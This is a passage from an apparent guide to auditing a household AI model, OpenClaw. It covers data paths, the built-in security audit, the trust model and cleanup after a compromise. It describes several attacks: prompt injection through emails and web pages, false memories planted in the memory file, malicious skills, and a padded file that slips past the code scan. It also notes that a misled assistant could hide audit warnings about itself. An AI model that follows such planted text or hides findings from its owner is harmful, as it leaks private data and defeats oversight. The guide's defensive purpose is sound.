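This table continues the record of Ruth's household. It lists what persists, how to revoke it, what she decided and what she gives up as a result. The table is written for an assistant that offers the necessary settings.

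| Path | What persists | How to revoke it | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and calendar | Access token, sent messages | The mail account's page of connected apps | Keep, but approve every message to someone outside the family | A prompt for each outside message |
| Overnight mailbox check | Any notes it saves | The assistant's schedule | Switch off | No summary waiting in the morning |
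| Shared folder | Copies on Colin's computer | Folder settings | Disconnect, and copy documents to a private folder | Ruth copies files by hand |
| Signed-in browser | Open sessions, history | Sign out at each site | Use a separate profile limited to two shops | No banking or general browsing |
| Memory file | Saved notes | Edit the file or restore an older copy | Save nothing during tasks that read outside text | The assistant learns less by itself |
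| Bill-filing skill | Anything its scripts changed | Delete it, then compare memory and settings with earlier copies | Replace with her own copy, containing only instructions | Ruth makes any updates |
| Local MCP server | Its search index | Remove it from the configuration and delete the index | Limit to a folder without medical or tax papers, and rebuild the index | Ruth attaches those papers herself |
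| Remote MCP server | Access token, order history | The grocery account's page of connected apps | Keep, but approve every order | One prompt a week |
| Transcripts and logs | Text from every task | Delete the files | Keep for 30 days | Less evidence if she discovers an attack late |
| Model provider | Whatever its policy allows | Account settings, as far as they work | Keep | Private text still leaves the laptop |

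Before the audit, data could leak to the care agency by 24 routes. The agency's text can now arrive by email or in a document that Ruth copies across, and the assistant can reach three stores: the mailbox, the remaining documents and the memory file. The assistant can send data to the agency only by email. That leaves 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 routes, all of which require Ruth's approval.

The count makes the result look a little better than it is. Ruth's mailbox still contains years of letters about her mother's health, and she still has to read the prompts. She would have preferred prompts only for messages that contain private papers, but few people can rely on an assistant to recognise those. The prompts are at least rare enough that she has a reasonable chance of paying attention to each one.

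Ruth also considers replacing the hosted model with one on her laptop, which would take the model provider off the list. This could make her assistant more vulnerable to hostile text, because small models are generally easier to mislead. OpenClaw's audit warns owners who run a model of up to 300 billion parameters (a measure of size) without a sandbox while web or browser tools are on. Few laptops can run anything larger. Ruth keeps the hosted model because hostile text worries her more than the provider does, but someone with a confidential source to protect might reasonably choose the local one.

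OpenClaw suggests having a reader agent, with no tools or only reading tools, summarise outside text for the main assistant. This is a looser version of CaMeL's separate reading model. The summary can still pass on a false claim without its source, so Ruth would need to stop the main assistant from saving such claims as facts.

### OpenClaw's built-in audit

OpenClaw can automate part of the audit with the command `openclaw security audit`, which compares its settings and files with a catalogue of known problems. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends using the command after any change to the settings and before making the assistant reachable over a network. The checks listed in *Security audit checks* include who can message the assistant, what its tools can do, who can reach its control port and browser, how well its files are protected, and which plugins load.

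| Finding | Severity | Can OpenClaw repair it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Other devices can reach the gateway without a password or token | Critical | No |
| The gateway's password has fewer than 24 characters | Warning | No |
| Anyone can send the assistant direct messages | Critical | No |
| Every user of the computer can change its stored state | Critical | Yes |
| Its settings or state are in a synchronised folder | Warning | No |
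| Commands run on the computer without approval | Warning or critical | No |
| Plugins load without a list of approved ones | Warning | No |

The automatic repair is deliberately narrow. It tightens file permissions, restricts open group chats to approved people and turns on redaction of sensitive details in logs. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, it doesn't change passwords or keys, disable tools, close network access or remove plugins. The most serious problems on the list may therefore remain after a successful repair.

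A deeper version of the audit also scans the code of plugins and skills and tries to connect to the running gateway. The scan checks up to 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips any file over 1 MiB, so an attacker could get past it with a padded file like the one Unit 42 found on ClawHub. The audit warns when it reaches its file limit, and the owner then has to inspect the remaining files by hand.

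Owners can hide findings they have accepted. The hidden findings stay in the detailed output, and a notice that can't be hidden shows that the list is incomplete. If the owner has kept the default of running commands without approval, a misled assistant could use a shell command to hide warnings about itself. Otherwise, the assistant normally needs approval to hide a finding this way.

OpenClaw recommends fixing open messaging combined with enabled tools first, followed by public network access, remote control of the browser, file permissions, plugins and the choice of model. That order suits an assistant that strangers can reach directly, but Ruth's accepts instructions only from her, so her main risks come from what it reads. None of the checks in the published catalogue, which is incomplete, looks for false notes in memory or changes to MCP tool definitions. A clean result would therefore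 cover only part of her audit.

### One trusted operator per gateway

OpenClaw's checks assume that the people who can give orders through a gateway all trust each other. In May 2026, its guidance described this as one trusted operator per gateway. By September, the guidance also covered a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw still offers no protection between users who might attack one another.

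If several people can message one assistant, each of them can use all its tools and permissions. OpenClaw can give each person a separate conversation, which prevents accidental mixing, but a conversation's label doesn't prove who is using it. If Ruth wanted to give Colin an assistant with its own private information, she would need a second gateway with its own credentials, preferably under a separate user account on the computer or on another machine. That would take more work to maintain, and the family would lose the convenience of sharing one assistant.

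The rule also determines which reports the developers treat as vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's *Trust model* says that they normally close reports of prompt injection that doesn't also get past a permission rule, a login check or a sandbox, as well as reports that assume hostile users on one shared gateway. This is a defensible way to run a bug tracker, since the developers can't fix every sentence that might mislead a model. But it could exclude the email that plants a false memory, or a web page that gets the assistant to misuse a tool it already has. An attack can be dangerous even if the developers don't count it as a vulnerability, and OpenClaw's own guidance says that nobody has solved prompt injection.

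### Repeating the audit

Some changes to an assistant are obvious, such as a new skill, but others happen silently, as when an MCP server changes its tools or a vendor updates a connector. Chung and Badhe recommend repeating the relevant tests after any important change to the model, operating system, tools, data sources, retention rules or logging. Their example is Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable pictures of the user's screen. Microsoft redesigned its consent and access controls in 2024, so earlier audits no longer described the product.

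Ruth can't repeat everything each time an app updates, so a more realistic schedule is to rerun the dummy-file test after an update to the assistant, compare tool definitions monthly, and go through the full list twice a year or after adding a path. She should keep the results with dates and version numbers, or she won't know what changed. She should also protect the record, because it describes exactly where her private data is.

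### What the vendor's servers hide

Even a thorough audit can't show Ruth everything that happens to data after it leaves her laptop. She can't see whether the model provider has deleted a conversation from its backups, which employees can read it, or whether the service has drawn conclusions about her that don't appear in her memory list. She can't inspect the grocery company's server either. FORGETMENOT shows that she can learn something by questioning a service, but details that the assistant doesn't mention may still be stored.

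Vendors can provide better evidence than a privacy policy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an Apple device, is one of the more open examples. Apple publishes records that let outsiders identify the software on its servers, offers researchers an environment for inspecting it, and has commissioned an independent examination. Chung and Badhe, who work for Google, point out that the examination covered how Apple sets up the servers, not how the AI service behaves. Outsiders also can't tell from knowing which software is running whether a request contained only the data the task needed.

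Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people rights to see and delete their data. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply those rights to everything that can influence an assistant's later behaviour. An owner who makes such a request still depends on the company to search all its systems and answer honestly. It is safest not to send particularly sensitive papers at all, though Ruth then has to do the work herself.

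### Cleaning up after a compromise

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* sets out four stages: contain the problem, replace the credentials, audit what happened and collect evidence for a report. The list covers the gateway well, but it doesn't mention false memories or changed instruction files, and a malicious skill can leave both behind after its removal. A fuller order for Ruth would be:

1. Stop the assistant and disconnect the laptop from the internet. Closing the chat window isn't enough, because scheduled tasks may continue.
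2. Copy the logs, transcripts, memory, instruction files and settings to a separate drive. OpenClaw normally keeps its logs in a temporary folder, which some computers empty when they restart.
3. Using a different, clean device, change the mail password first, because other accounts send their reset links there. Then sign out all open sessions, revoke the assistant's tokens and replace any keys it could read.
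4. Remove the skill, plugin or server that caused the problem. If its code ran on the laptop, treat the laptop as infected and reinstall the system if there is any doubt.
5. Restore memory, instruction and configuration files from copies made before the attack, and check for unfamiliar scheduled jobs.
6. Look through sent mail, orders, payments, deleted files and shared documents for anything the assistant did. Warn people who may have received a false message or whose information may have leaked.
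7. Reconnect one path at a time, starting with those Ruth needs most, and repeat the harmless tests on each.

The third step needs another device because the attacker could capture any new passwords Ruth sets on the infected laptop. The fifth step is hard if she has no old copies. She would have to read every saved note and delete any she can't trace to something she said herself, even if many of the deleted notes are true.

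If the problem was one false memory from an email and no code ran, she probably doesn't need to reinstall anything. She should still check what the assistant did after it saved the memory and before she found it. If the shared folder was involved, Colin also needs to check his computer, because a hostile instruction file could otherwise come back the next time the folder syncs.
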